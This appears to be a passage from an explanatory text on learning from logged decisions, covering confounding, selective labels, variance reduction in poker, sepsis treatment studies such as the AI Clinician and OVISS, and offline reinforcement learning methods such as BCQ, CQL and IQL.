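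One test of the method used human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. It estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models, using labels collected for different models. With a panel of small models as the judge, the estimated win rate was off by 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 13.0 for the standard doubly robust estimator. With a cruder measure of similarity, based on shared words and phrases, the method had no advantage. Its error was 11.4 points, compared with 10.5 for the standard estimator.

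The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. This is risky for the desk, where the frank discount reply and the vague one may differ by a single sentence about the price going back up. They would score as similar on most measures but lead to very different outcomes.

Another approach limits what the policy can choose. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) train a policy to pick from a fixed set of prompts, and an unchanged language model writes the text. If the logging policy chose evenly among 100 prompts, a policy that always uses one of them learns from about 1% of the log, with each of those records weighted by 100. The researchers therefore weight sentences instead of prompts. If 20 of the prompts lead to nearly the same sentence, such a sentence appears in a fifth of the log, and the weight falls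 to about 5. They report a fivefold increase in performance on a benchmark of personalised film descriptions, where a program simulates the users' responses. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) uses the same benchmark to develop a method for logs that don't record the prompts.

For AI agents that take many actions in a row, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulation instead of weights. It trains a model on the log to simulate what would happen under the new policy, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

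A desk that wants to keep using real outcomes can separate the decision from the wording. The health-coaching evaluation did this by assessing the coach's choice of tool and style of answer, not its exact words. Similarly, the desk's software could choose at random between offering a discount, offering a pause and confirming the cancellation, record the probability of the option it chose, and let a language model write the reply. If every option always has a probability of at least 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. The desk could then learn from the log which offer keeps customers, but not which wording of that offer works best.

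## Telling the effect of a decision from circumstances and luck

When software picks each reply at random and records the probability of picking it, a customer service desk can learn from the log. But many logs record decisions that people made for reasons they never wrote down. When a customer in such a log stays, it may be because of the reply, because people tend to give that reply to customers who were likely to stay anyway, or because of chance. Some decisions also prevent the outcome that would have shown whether they were right.

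### When the log leaves out the reason

Suppose that in the earlier log, support staff had chosen who got the discount in the same pattern as the software did, and nobody had recorded how much each customer used the service. The desk would know only that 58% of customers stayed after a discount and 72% stayed without one, and might conclude that discounts drive people away. Usage is a confounder here, meaning a circumstance that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

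A larger log only makes the desk more certain of the wrong answer. The true effect of the discount is +10 points, but with 1,000 records, the 95% interval for its apparent effect runs from about −20 to −8 points. With a million records in the same proportions, the interval runs from −14.2 to −13.8.

Some unrecorded circumstances don't cause this problem. Customers who are moving abroad will probably leave, but if staff offer them the discount as often as to other customers, these customers lower both rates about equally.

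If software had made the offers and stored its propensities, the desk could also get the correct ten-point gain without the usage column, by weighting by those propensities. The difficult logs are those in which people made the decisions or nobody kept the software's propensities.

### Ways to deal with a hidden confounder

The most reliable solution is to make some of the decisions at random. If a coin toss decided which reply each of 1,000 customers got, the estimated effect would be unbiased, with a standard error of 3 points. That would be a better estimate than the million confounded records could give. Staff who dislike the idea could toss the coin only for customers they are undecided about, but the result would then apply only to such customers.

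When nobody randomised the decision, differences between members of staff can sometimes be used instead to estimate its effect. Suppose a phone system sends each customer to whichever of two agents is free, and Anna offers a discount to 70% of her customers while Ben offers it to 30%. If the share of customers who stay is 4 percentage points higher for Anna, then 40 extra discounts per 100 customers kept 4 extra customers, so the estimated effect of a discount is 4/40, or 10 percentage points. This comparison works even if each agent picks customers for unrecorded reasons, because both start with the same mix of customers.

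This estimate is wrong if Anna is also better at persuading customers. It assumes that she would make an offer to anyone who would get one from Ben, and it applies only to customers who would get an offer from her but not from him. It also needs more data than a randomised test of the discount. By the sample-size formula below, detecting the 4-point difference takes about 2,200 customers per agent, while the randomised test takes about 350 per reply.

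Staff can also record why they made an offer. A field with options such as "complained about the price" and "sounded undecided" would let the desk compare customers whom staff judged to be similar. This removes the confounding only if the field captures everything that influenced the choice, and an agent may respond to a customer's tone of voice without noticing.

If none of this is possible, the desk can at least work out how strong a hidden circumstance would have to be to change the conclusion. In the raw figures, 42% of customers leave after a discount and 28% leave without one, so the risk ratio is 1.5. Let a be how many times more common the hidden trait is among customers who got the discount, and b how many times more likely the trait makes a customer to leave. Confounding by this trait can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

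a × b / (a + b − 1).

Light users were 80% of the customers with a discount and 20% of those without one, so a = 4. Among customers with the discount, light users are 5 times as likely to leave as heavy users (50% against 10%). The ratio is smaller among those without it, so b = 5. This gives a factor of 2.5, so the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The true ratio is 0.75, because 30% of customers would leave if everyone got the discount and 40% would leave if nobody did.

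In practice nobody knows a and b for a trait that isn't in the log. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, is the value that both would need to reach for the trait to explain away the whole association:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the risk ratio. For 1.5 it is 2.37. Somebody who knows the customers then has to decide whether such a strong hidden trait is plausible.

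### Outcomes that the decision itself prevents

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this in machine learning in 2017. They called it the selective labels problem because the outcome a model learns to predict, its "label", exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. The support desk, by contrast, learns whether each customer stayed, whichever reply it sent.

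Suppose a loan officer meets 1,000 applicants with the same recorded income and credit history, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600, 540 repay. A model fitted to the bank's records would predict a 90% chance of repayment for any applicant with this income and history. But the officer may have noticed things at the meeting that aren't in the records. If only 60% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate for all 1,000 would have been 78%.

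Without further assumptions, the bank can conclude from its records only that the repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants would be between 54%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 94%, if all of them would have. Records of more approved loans can't narrow this range, but an assumption about the refused applicants can. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods that limit how far the average outcome may differ between selected and unselected people whose recorded characteristics are similar. If the bank assumes that refused applicants would repay at least half as often as approved ones, but no more often than them, the range narrows to between 72% and 90%.

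In medicine, a closely related problem has been known as verification bias since at least 1983. Patients get a definitive diagnosis only if doctors send them for a definitive test, and doctors choose whom to send based on how patients look and what they report. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites Corbin and colleagues (2023), who found that checking a model only on patients with a recorded diagnosis can give a badly wrong estimate of how it would perform on everyone else.

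Weighting can't correct the records if some kinds of people are never selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is normal, because cases that people find easy to reject never enter the labelled data. If every loan officer refuses applicants without an income, those applicants have no repayment records to weight.

### How differences between judges fill part of the gap

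Bail decisions have the same structure as loan decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released. The judge also gets information from seeing the defendant in court that a program limited to the file doesn't have.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail in New York City using a fact about the courts: judges differ in how many defendants they release, and which judge hears a case is close to random. Lakkaraju and colleagues had described the resulting comparison, which they called contraction. With invented numbers, it works like this:

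1. Two judges each hear 100 cases of the same general kind. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss it.
2. A program ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk.
3. The researchers remove the 10 with the highest risk, as though the program had jailed them. If 7 of those 10 missed their court date, the remaining 80 include 11 who did.
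4. The program and the strict judge have now each released 80 people from comparable groups of 100, with 11 missed court dates against 14.

Every outcome in this comparison was recorded, because the lenient judge released everyone in it. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime without increasing the number of people jailed.

The comparison can show what would happen if a program jailed more defendants than the lenient judge did, but not what would happen if it released someone whom even that judge would jail. It also counts only the outcome the researchers chose, so a judge who jailed a defendant to protect a witness might look bad at predicting missed court dates.

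*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what the data can establish about an algorithm's performance under different assumptions. When judges act on information missing from the file, the data give only a range for that performance, and the paper derives such ranges for certain measures of error. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same file, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that people with any given file had some real chance of either decision.

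Human judgement can fill some of the gap, because a loan officer can give an opinion on every applicant, including the refused ones. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses experts' decisions as labels where experts would consistently make the same decision, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. The motivating case is a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides that a call needs investigation. In simulations with outcomes missing in this way, the combined method did best in every case except the one designed to make it fail. The missing outcomes lowered the performance of every method that used outcomes, but not of the model trained only on experts' decisions, which are never missing.

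Experts can agree on a mistake. A loan officer who refuses everyone without an income never sees whether any of them would repay, and so can't learn from experience which refusals were wrong. The bank could get the missing outcomes by making a small share of its loans to randomly chosen applicants from the refused group, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

### How many customers it takes to see past luck

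Even when every outcome is recorded and a coin chooses every reply, some customers stay or leave for reasons unrelated to the desk. Unlike confounding, this kind of error does shrink as the log grows, but slowly. To compare two replies with retention rates p₁ and p₂, the desk needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

customers for each reply. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power.

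To tell 70% retention from 69%, the desk needs about 33,000 customers per reply, which is 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.214), or 3.32, divided by 0.0001. At 1,000 cancellation requests a month, the 66,000 customers for both replies would take five and a half years to arrive, and the last outcomes would come six months later. Telling 70% from 60% takes only about 350 customers per reply. The earlier figures for advertisements and support replies were lower because they only required the true difference to be twice its standard error, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance takes about twice as much data.

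A single outcome contains almost no information about the quality of the decision. Suppose a manager knows that one reply keeps 70% of customers and another keeps 60%, and thinks an agent was equally likely to have sent either one. After learning that the customer stayed, the manager should raise the probability that the agent sent the better reply from 50% to 54%.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which is known as outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the result of each. The students knew that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good. Students who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it did.

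Outcome bias makes it less useful to show raters what happened next. In the simulated shops of *RLHS*, the outcome was a fixed fact about the product, so a rater who marked the chatbot down had a good reason. But if a customer happens to leave through bad luck after an honest, well-judged reply, a rater who learns of it might mark the reply down.

Training on logged outcomes favours whatever action came before a success, even if the success was due to luck. Over thousands of records, the lucky and unlucky cases largely cancel, but a person reviewing one case can't average out luck this way.

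### Removing luck from poker results

Poker shows how much one can gain by correcting for luck directly instead of waiting for it to average out. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) points out that it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

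Their method corrects each result for the chance events on the way to it. Let u(o) be any estimate of how much the player's position is worth after chance event o, and let E[u] be its average over all the events that could have happened. The method adds

E[u] − u(o)

to the player's winnings. For example, suppose the next card is a heart with probability 0.2. A heart makes the position worth 20 chips, and any other card makes it worth −5, so the average is 0. If a heart comes and the player wins 25 chips, the correction is −20 and the hand counts as a win of 5. If another card comes, the correction is +5. The average correction is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 5 = 0, so over many hands the corrections leave the player's expected winnings unchanged. This is true even if the estimates of 20 and −5 are poor, because the same numbers appear in both parts of the correction. Poor estimates only remove less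 of the luck.

An earlier method, MIVAT, applied this correction to the cards. AIVAT, by Burch and colleagues, extended it to the program's own random choices. A good poker program bluffs at random with known probabilities, so a bluff that happens to come at a good moment is partly luck. AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program might have held. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, and the program's strategy gives the probability of reaching the same point with each of them.

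When a program played a million hands against itself, the standard deviation of the result per hand was 26.0 chips if the researchers simply counted winnings. MIVAT reduced it to 21.3, MIVAT with averaging over unseen cards to 16.1, and AIVAT to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision falls with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs less than a tenth as many hands as counting winnings does. With the same reduction, an 80,000-hand match would be as informative as more than 800,000 hands judged by winnings alone.

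The value estimates in that test were crude. The reduction was 99.8% for self-play in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough for the researchers to calculate nearly perfect values. The same values fitted less well against an opponent that called and raised at random, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategy the researchers used. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the technique worked even better with the poker program DeepStack than in Burch's no-limit test.

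The saving matters because professionals' time is expensive. In the match that established the program Libratus as superhuman, four professionals played for 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Later evaluations used AIVAT, including the evaluation of the six-player program Pluribus.

AIVAT needs the true probabilities of the chance events it corrects for. These are known for card deals and a program's own strategy, but nobody knows the probability that a particular subscriber will lose their job. In a randomised test, the desk can still use part of the idea by predicting each customer's retention before the reply and subtracting that prediction from the outcome. Random assignment makes the predictions equal on average in both groups, so subtracting them doesn't bias the comparison. Knowing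 only whether a customer is a heavy or light user would reduce the number of customers needed by about 18%. This is useful but far less than a tenfold reduction, because most of what makes people stay or leave isn't in the record.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Intensive care has all these difficulties at once. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. In septic shock, blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls so far that vital organs get too little blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They reconsider the treatment every few hours, and hospitals store most of the measurements and doses.

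In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician learned from old records how to dose fluids and vasopressors, and its rewards depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* puts the number of US patients in the data at 96,000. Using the treatments doctors had actually given, the researchers estimated that the learned policy had a higher value than the doctors' own. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice.

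Confounding by severity could produce the same pattern even if the advice had no benefit. If doctors give ordinary doses to typical patients and extreme doses to patients who are collapsing, a policy that recommends ordinary doses will match the treatment of patients who were likely to survive anyway. The AI Clinician adjusted for many recorded signs of severity, so any remaining confounding depends on what the doctors saw that was missing from the records.

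Gottesman and colleagues made this criticism in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care. They asked whether such a system has access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, whether the learned policy would behave as intended with new patients, and how much evidence remains after the weighting. If doctors give the recommended dose at 40% of decision points, only about 1% of patients get it five times in a row. A dataset of thousands can therefore shrink to a few dozen relevant patients, and luck in those few has a large effect on the estimate.

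*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) examined the treatments that the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients. The system's advice to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure was one point of dispute. Some of that advice may be sound, because a normal reading can mean either that a patient doesn't need the drug or that a vasopressor they are already receiving is working. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave more details about the system and described it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive-care records.

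### When to add vasopressin

In the later OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question and tested their answer much more thoroughly. Doctors usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and often add a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* describes a policy, trained on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, that decided each hour only whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

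The researchers then evaluated the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%, and would have started it when the norepinephrine dose was lower. Weighted estimates favoured the rule. In hours when treatment agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times those when treatment differed (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

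This doesn't measure what would happen if hospitals adopted the rule. Severity could again explain the result, since doctors tend to wait until a patient is getting worse before they add vasopressin. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes higher mortality among patients who were on more norepinephrine or had higher lactate when vasopressin began, and attributes survival mainly to how ill they were at that point, not to the exact timing. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for both measurements, but they had no data on the source of the infection or on how quickly doctors brought it under control.

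They report an E-value of 1.46, which can be checked with the formula above. Because deaths are common in septic shock, we approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, so E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46. The less favourable end of the interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27.

To explain away the apparent benefit, an unrecorded factor would therefore need to be about 1.5 times as common among patients whose treatment agreed with the rule, and to reduce the risk of death by a similar ratio, after adjusting for everything in the record. The paper describes a factor that raises both agreement and mortality, but that would hide a benefit instead of creating a false one. Having an infection that surgeons could drain within an hour is plausibly a factor this strong, so the E-value gives limited reassurance.

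Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran falsification tests, which look for an association where there should be none. In one, they checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. They found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But this test could hardly have detected confounding by severity, because severe illness doesn't make death more likely in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones. A better test would use an outcome that depends on severity but not on vasopressin.

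The results also depended on the researchers' choices. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they divided the records into two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. When they reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio became 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, also advises caution, because the benefit was larger than earlier research would suggest. Across randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk ratio for death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The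 guide adds that the finding is not implausible, because subgroup results from an earlier trial support the idea that timing matters.

### A trial of earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial called VASSPR has since tested earlier vasopressin directly, though not the OVISS rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. One recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached a dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other once they reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from either recommendation. The hospital and month determined each patient's assigned strategy, regardless of how ill the patient looked, which removes the confounding that OVISS could only adjust for.

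The results appeared in October 2026. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that 31.8% of patients under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one died within 28 days, among 3,959 patients in all. The difference was not statistically significant. The two studies compared fairly similar doses but different shares of patients:

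| | Patients given vasopressin | Median dose of other vasopressors at the start |
|---|---|---|
| OVISS, doctors' decisions | 31% | 0.37 |
| OVISS, the learned rule | 87% | 0.20 |
| VASSPR, late strategy | 43% | 0.34 |
| VASSPR, early strategy | 68% | 0.14 |

The VASSPR shares refer to patients whose treatment was likely to differ between the strategies, and the OVISS doses are for norepinephrine alone.

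The trial makes it less likely that starting vasopressin earlier saves many lives, regardless of which patients get it, but it doesn't exclude a small benefit. If we assume the two groups were the same size and ignore that patients in the same hospital resemble each other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths to 2 points more. Peltan and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 5.4 points. By the formula above, reliably detecting the 1.2-point difference they observed would require about 24,000 patients per strategy.

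A rule that picks the right patients could still do better than a fixed threshold. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* mentions plans to use the OVISS model in hospitals and reports that outcomes were worse when doctors started even earlier than the model advised. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published prospective trial of the rule itself.

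On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, but this advice has been tested only indirectly. A large trial, discussed in clinicians' comments on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with more fluids and later vasopressors. It found no difference in deaths at 90 days. The trial compared two general strategies in emergency departments, so it can't show whether doses tailored to each patient would help.

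### Whether physicians' judgements would have done better

A physician who compares two treatment plans for the same patient avoids one form of confounding, because the patient is equally ill under both. A physician at the bedside may also know about something the data omit, such as an undrained abscess, which a rater who has only the electronic record would miss. But if the physician's belief about which plan works better comes from years of seeing vasopressin given to patients who then died, that belief contains the same confounding as the log, and nobody can correct it by reweighting.

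Judgements help when outcomes are missing. A physician can assess a treatment that no patient in the records received, or suggest a likely diagnosis for someone who never had the test. But a physician's opinion of an untried treatment is a prediction, and physicians have had little chance to learn from their mistakes about patients who never had the test or treatment. Selective labels matter less for the sepsis studies than for programs that learn to diagnose, because hospital deaths are recorded whatever the treatment.

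Luck is harder to assess. A physician who reviews a case after a death is open to outcome bias. Judging the decision before the result is known prevents this, but either way the physician has little evidence of what the drug did for that patient. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that sepsis treatments clearly affect outcomes on average, but their effect on an individual is "largely unknowable" because the illness is so complex.

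Physicians also disagreed about when to start vasopressin. Some intensive-care doctors added it early and others waited, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis*, which quotes Peltan as explaining that there had been little evidence on the timing. A reward model fitted to these doctors' comparisons would have learned which practice was more common among them. Physicians' judgements would be more useful for choosing what to aim for, such as how to weigh survival against months on dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives such preferences from clinical notes. Physicians' knowledge of what the record leaves out is also needed to judge whether an E-value of 1.46 is reassuring.

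## Learning a sequence of decisions from a fixed record

Doctors treating sepsis choose new doses every few hours, and few patients in the AI Clinician's records are likely to have received the recommended dose many times in a row. The subscription desk would also have few records that match its plan if it planned a series of messages instead of a single reply. Suppose it writes to each customer once a month for ten months, and each message independently has a 50% chance of including an offer. There are 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely sequences, so any given plan, such as "offers in months 2, 5 and 9 only", matches about one record in 1,024.

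Inverse propensity weighting still gives the right answer on average. Each matching record gets a weight of 1/0.5^10, or 1,024, and every other record gets 0. But a log of 10,000 customers has only about ten matching records, so a retention estimate of 60% would have a standard error of around 15 points. With twenty monthly choices, about one record in a million would match, and the log would probably contain none.

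### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

The desk can use far more of its log if it also learns from customers whose messages matched the plan in only one month. This requires assuming that what happens next depends only on the customer's current situation and the desk's next action, not on how the customer got into that situation. If the situation is just the month and whether the customer is active or wavering, there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations of month, status and message. The 10,000 customers supply up to 100,000 monthly steps, or about 2,500 per combination.

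To join these steps together, the desk needs to know how much future reward each action leads to. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following a policy afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. For the best possible policy, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that this function must satisfy, known as the Bellman equation:

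Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action available in it. An action's value is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever situation follows. One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the values and repeatedly recalculating them from the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 passes reduce it to less than a tenth of its starting size.

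Calculating the average over s′ requires knowing how likely each next situation is. Q-learning uses recorded steps instead. For each step in the log, consisting of a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. The part in square brackets is the target. If the current value is $40, the target is $60 and η = 0.1, the new value is $42.

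This formula doesn't use propensities, so the desk could apply it to a log that lacks them, but it doesn't correct for hidden confounders.

### Combining parts of two records

Because Q-learning works one step at a time, it can find a plan that no customer in the log received. The following example has two steps and no discounting, and each row stands for the average of many customers:

| | First message | What followed | Second message | Total |
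|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Large discount: −$30 | Customer wavers | Help with using the service: +$60 | $30 |
| **Group 2** | Offer to pause: $0 | Customer wavers | Standard reminder: +$15 | $15 |

For a wavering customer, help is worth $60 and a reminder $15. One step earlier, the discount is worth −$30 + $60 = $30 and the pause $0 + $60 = $60, because the Bellman equation assumes that the desk will then send the better second message. The best plan is therefore to offer a pause and then help, for a total of $60. Lecture slides from Stanford call this trajectory stitching and give it as the reason offline methods can improve on imitation. A desk that imitated its more successful group would earn only $30.

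The calculation is right only if "wavering" means the same in both groups. Customers who have just returned from a pause may have lost the habit of using the service, so help might earn $20 from them instead of $60. The mistake wouldn't show up in the log, because nobody in it received help after a pause.

Imitation can do as well as offline reinforcement learning when the records already show good decisions from beginning to end, since there is then little to combine. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that offline reinforcement learning can still do better than behavioural cloning (imitation of recorded actions) on expert data in some environments, such as those where success depends on getting a few critical decisions right. If only the second message affects whether a customer stays, for example, a value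 function can identify that message as the important one, whereas imitation copies both equally closely. The paper also shows that on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning can learn more from sufficiently varied, imperfect records than imitation learns from an expert's.

### Why actions missing from the log look too good

Now suppose the desk could also phone a wavering customer, which it has never done. A call would really be worth $20. Q-learning can go wrong as follows:

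1. The desk represents Q with a neural network, which outputs a value for every action, including the call. No record constrains that value, and it happens to be $90.
2. The target for offering a pause uses the highest value available to a wavering customer. That is now $90 instead of $60, so training raises the value of the pause to $90. It also raises the value of the discount from $30 to $60.
3. The error has spread to actions that are in the log. If there were earlier messages, training would pass it on to those too.
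4. The finished policy phones every wavering customer and earns $20 from each.

In online learning, the policy's first calls would produce records showing $20, and training on them would correct the estimate. A fixed log doesn't gain these records, so the error remains however long training continues.

Taking the maximum also favours estimates that are too high by chance, as picking the best-looking of many policies does. Here the errors add up because each one enters the target for the previous step. If the maximum is $15 too high at each of ten steps, the first value will be about $150 too high.

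Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that learns a Q-function along with a policy for continuous actions such as joint movements. In one experiment, two copies of DDPG learned simultaneously from the same data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. The two had started from different policies, and only the one in control could test its mistaken estimates.

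Even with a dataset of a million steps and a lot of random variation in the actions, the algorithm's value estimates were still unstable and it performed poorly. When the million steps came from an expert, the algorithm overestimated actions that the expert hadn't taken and soon began to choose them. Its value estimates grew without limit and it failed to learn, although simply imitating the data would have worked.

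### Staying close to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits which actions the maximum can consider. In its simplest form the target becomes

r + γ × max over the actions a′ recorded in s′ of Q(s′, a′).

This rule excludes the phone call, so the pause is again worth $60. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if each action always has the same result, the rule does at least as well as the logging policy from any situation in the log.

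In realistic problems few situations occur twice, so the log may contain only one action for each. BCQ therefore trains a second model to generate actions like those the logging policy would probably have taken. It makes small adjustments to several of these candidates and chooses the one with the highest value. The method can combine good parts of different records, but it is limited by how much those records vary. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods for fixed data failed to outperform the logging policy when all the data came from that one policy.

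### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps every action available but lowers the values of those the log doesn't support. Training minimises

α × [average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

The last term is the usual requirement that values match their targets on recorded steps. The first term lowers the value of what the new policy wants to do and raises the value of what the logging policy did. For a single step, setting the derivative to zero gives

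Q(s, a) = target − α × (w − 1), where w = π(a | s) / π₀(a | s).

The ratio w is the inverse propensity weight, so CQL subtracts more from the estimated values of actions with larger weights. Suppose the logging policy sent one message 10% of the time and another 90%, while the new policy sends each half the time. With α = $2, CQL lowers the rare message's estimated value by $8 (w = 5) and raises the common one's by $0.89 (w = 0.56). On average, the new policy's estimated value falls by $3.56. If the log never contains an action, no squared-error term counteracts the reduction, so the action's estimated value keeps falling for as long as the new policy chooses it.

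Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the new policy will not exceed its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so a single action can still be overrated, as the common message slightly is in the example. In simulated tasks, CQL often achieved two to five times the total reward of earlier methods.

The penalty also has a drawback when the log contains mostly bad decisions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random records of simulated robots walking and running, and found that CQL performed worse as the random share increased. This is probably because the penalty raises the values of actions that are common in the log, whether or not they are good.

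### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates a value V(s) for each situation from the actions recorded there, then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. If V were the plain average over recorded actions, this would only measure how good the logging policy was. IQL instead chooses V to minimise

average of [weight × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²],

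where the weight is λ for actions with Q above V, and 1 − λ for those below. With λ above 0.5, the better actions have more influence.

Suppose equal numbers of wavering customers received help, worth $60, and a reminder, worth $15. With λ = 0.5, V is the average, $37.50. With λ = 0.9 it is $55.50, and with λ = 0.99 it is $59.55. As λ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, and the calculation never uses the value of a phone call. The policy can then learn by imitating recorded actions, with extra weight on those that did better than V.

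In IQL, Q averages the results of an action before V compares actions, so one lucky outcome doesn't necessarily make an action look good. But if only two customers received some message and both happened to stay, the message's Q will be too high, and a λ close to 1 will give that overestimate extra weight in V.

### Pessimism

All of these methods are pessimistic about actions with little evidence. The simplest pessimistic rule scores each action with a lower confidence bound, such as

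average recorded reward − c / √n,

where n is the number of times the action appears in the log and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose help earned $60 on average from 400 customers, and phone calls earned $90 on average from four. With c = $100, the scores are $55 and $40, so the desk sends help.

Pessimism suits a fixed log because underrating an action may make the desk miss an opportunity, whereas overrating one will lead the policy to favor it. Online algorithms often do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes as optimism. An online policy that overrates phone calls will make some, and the results will show what they earn.

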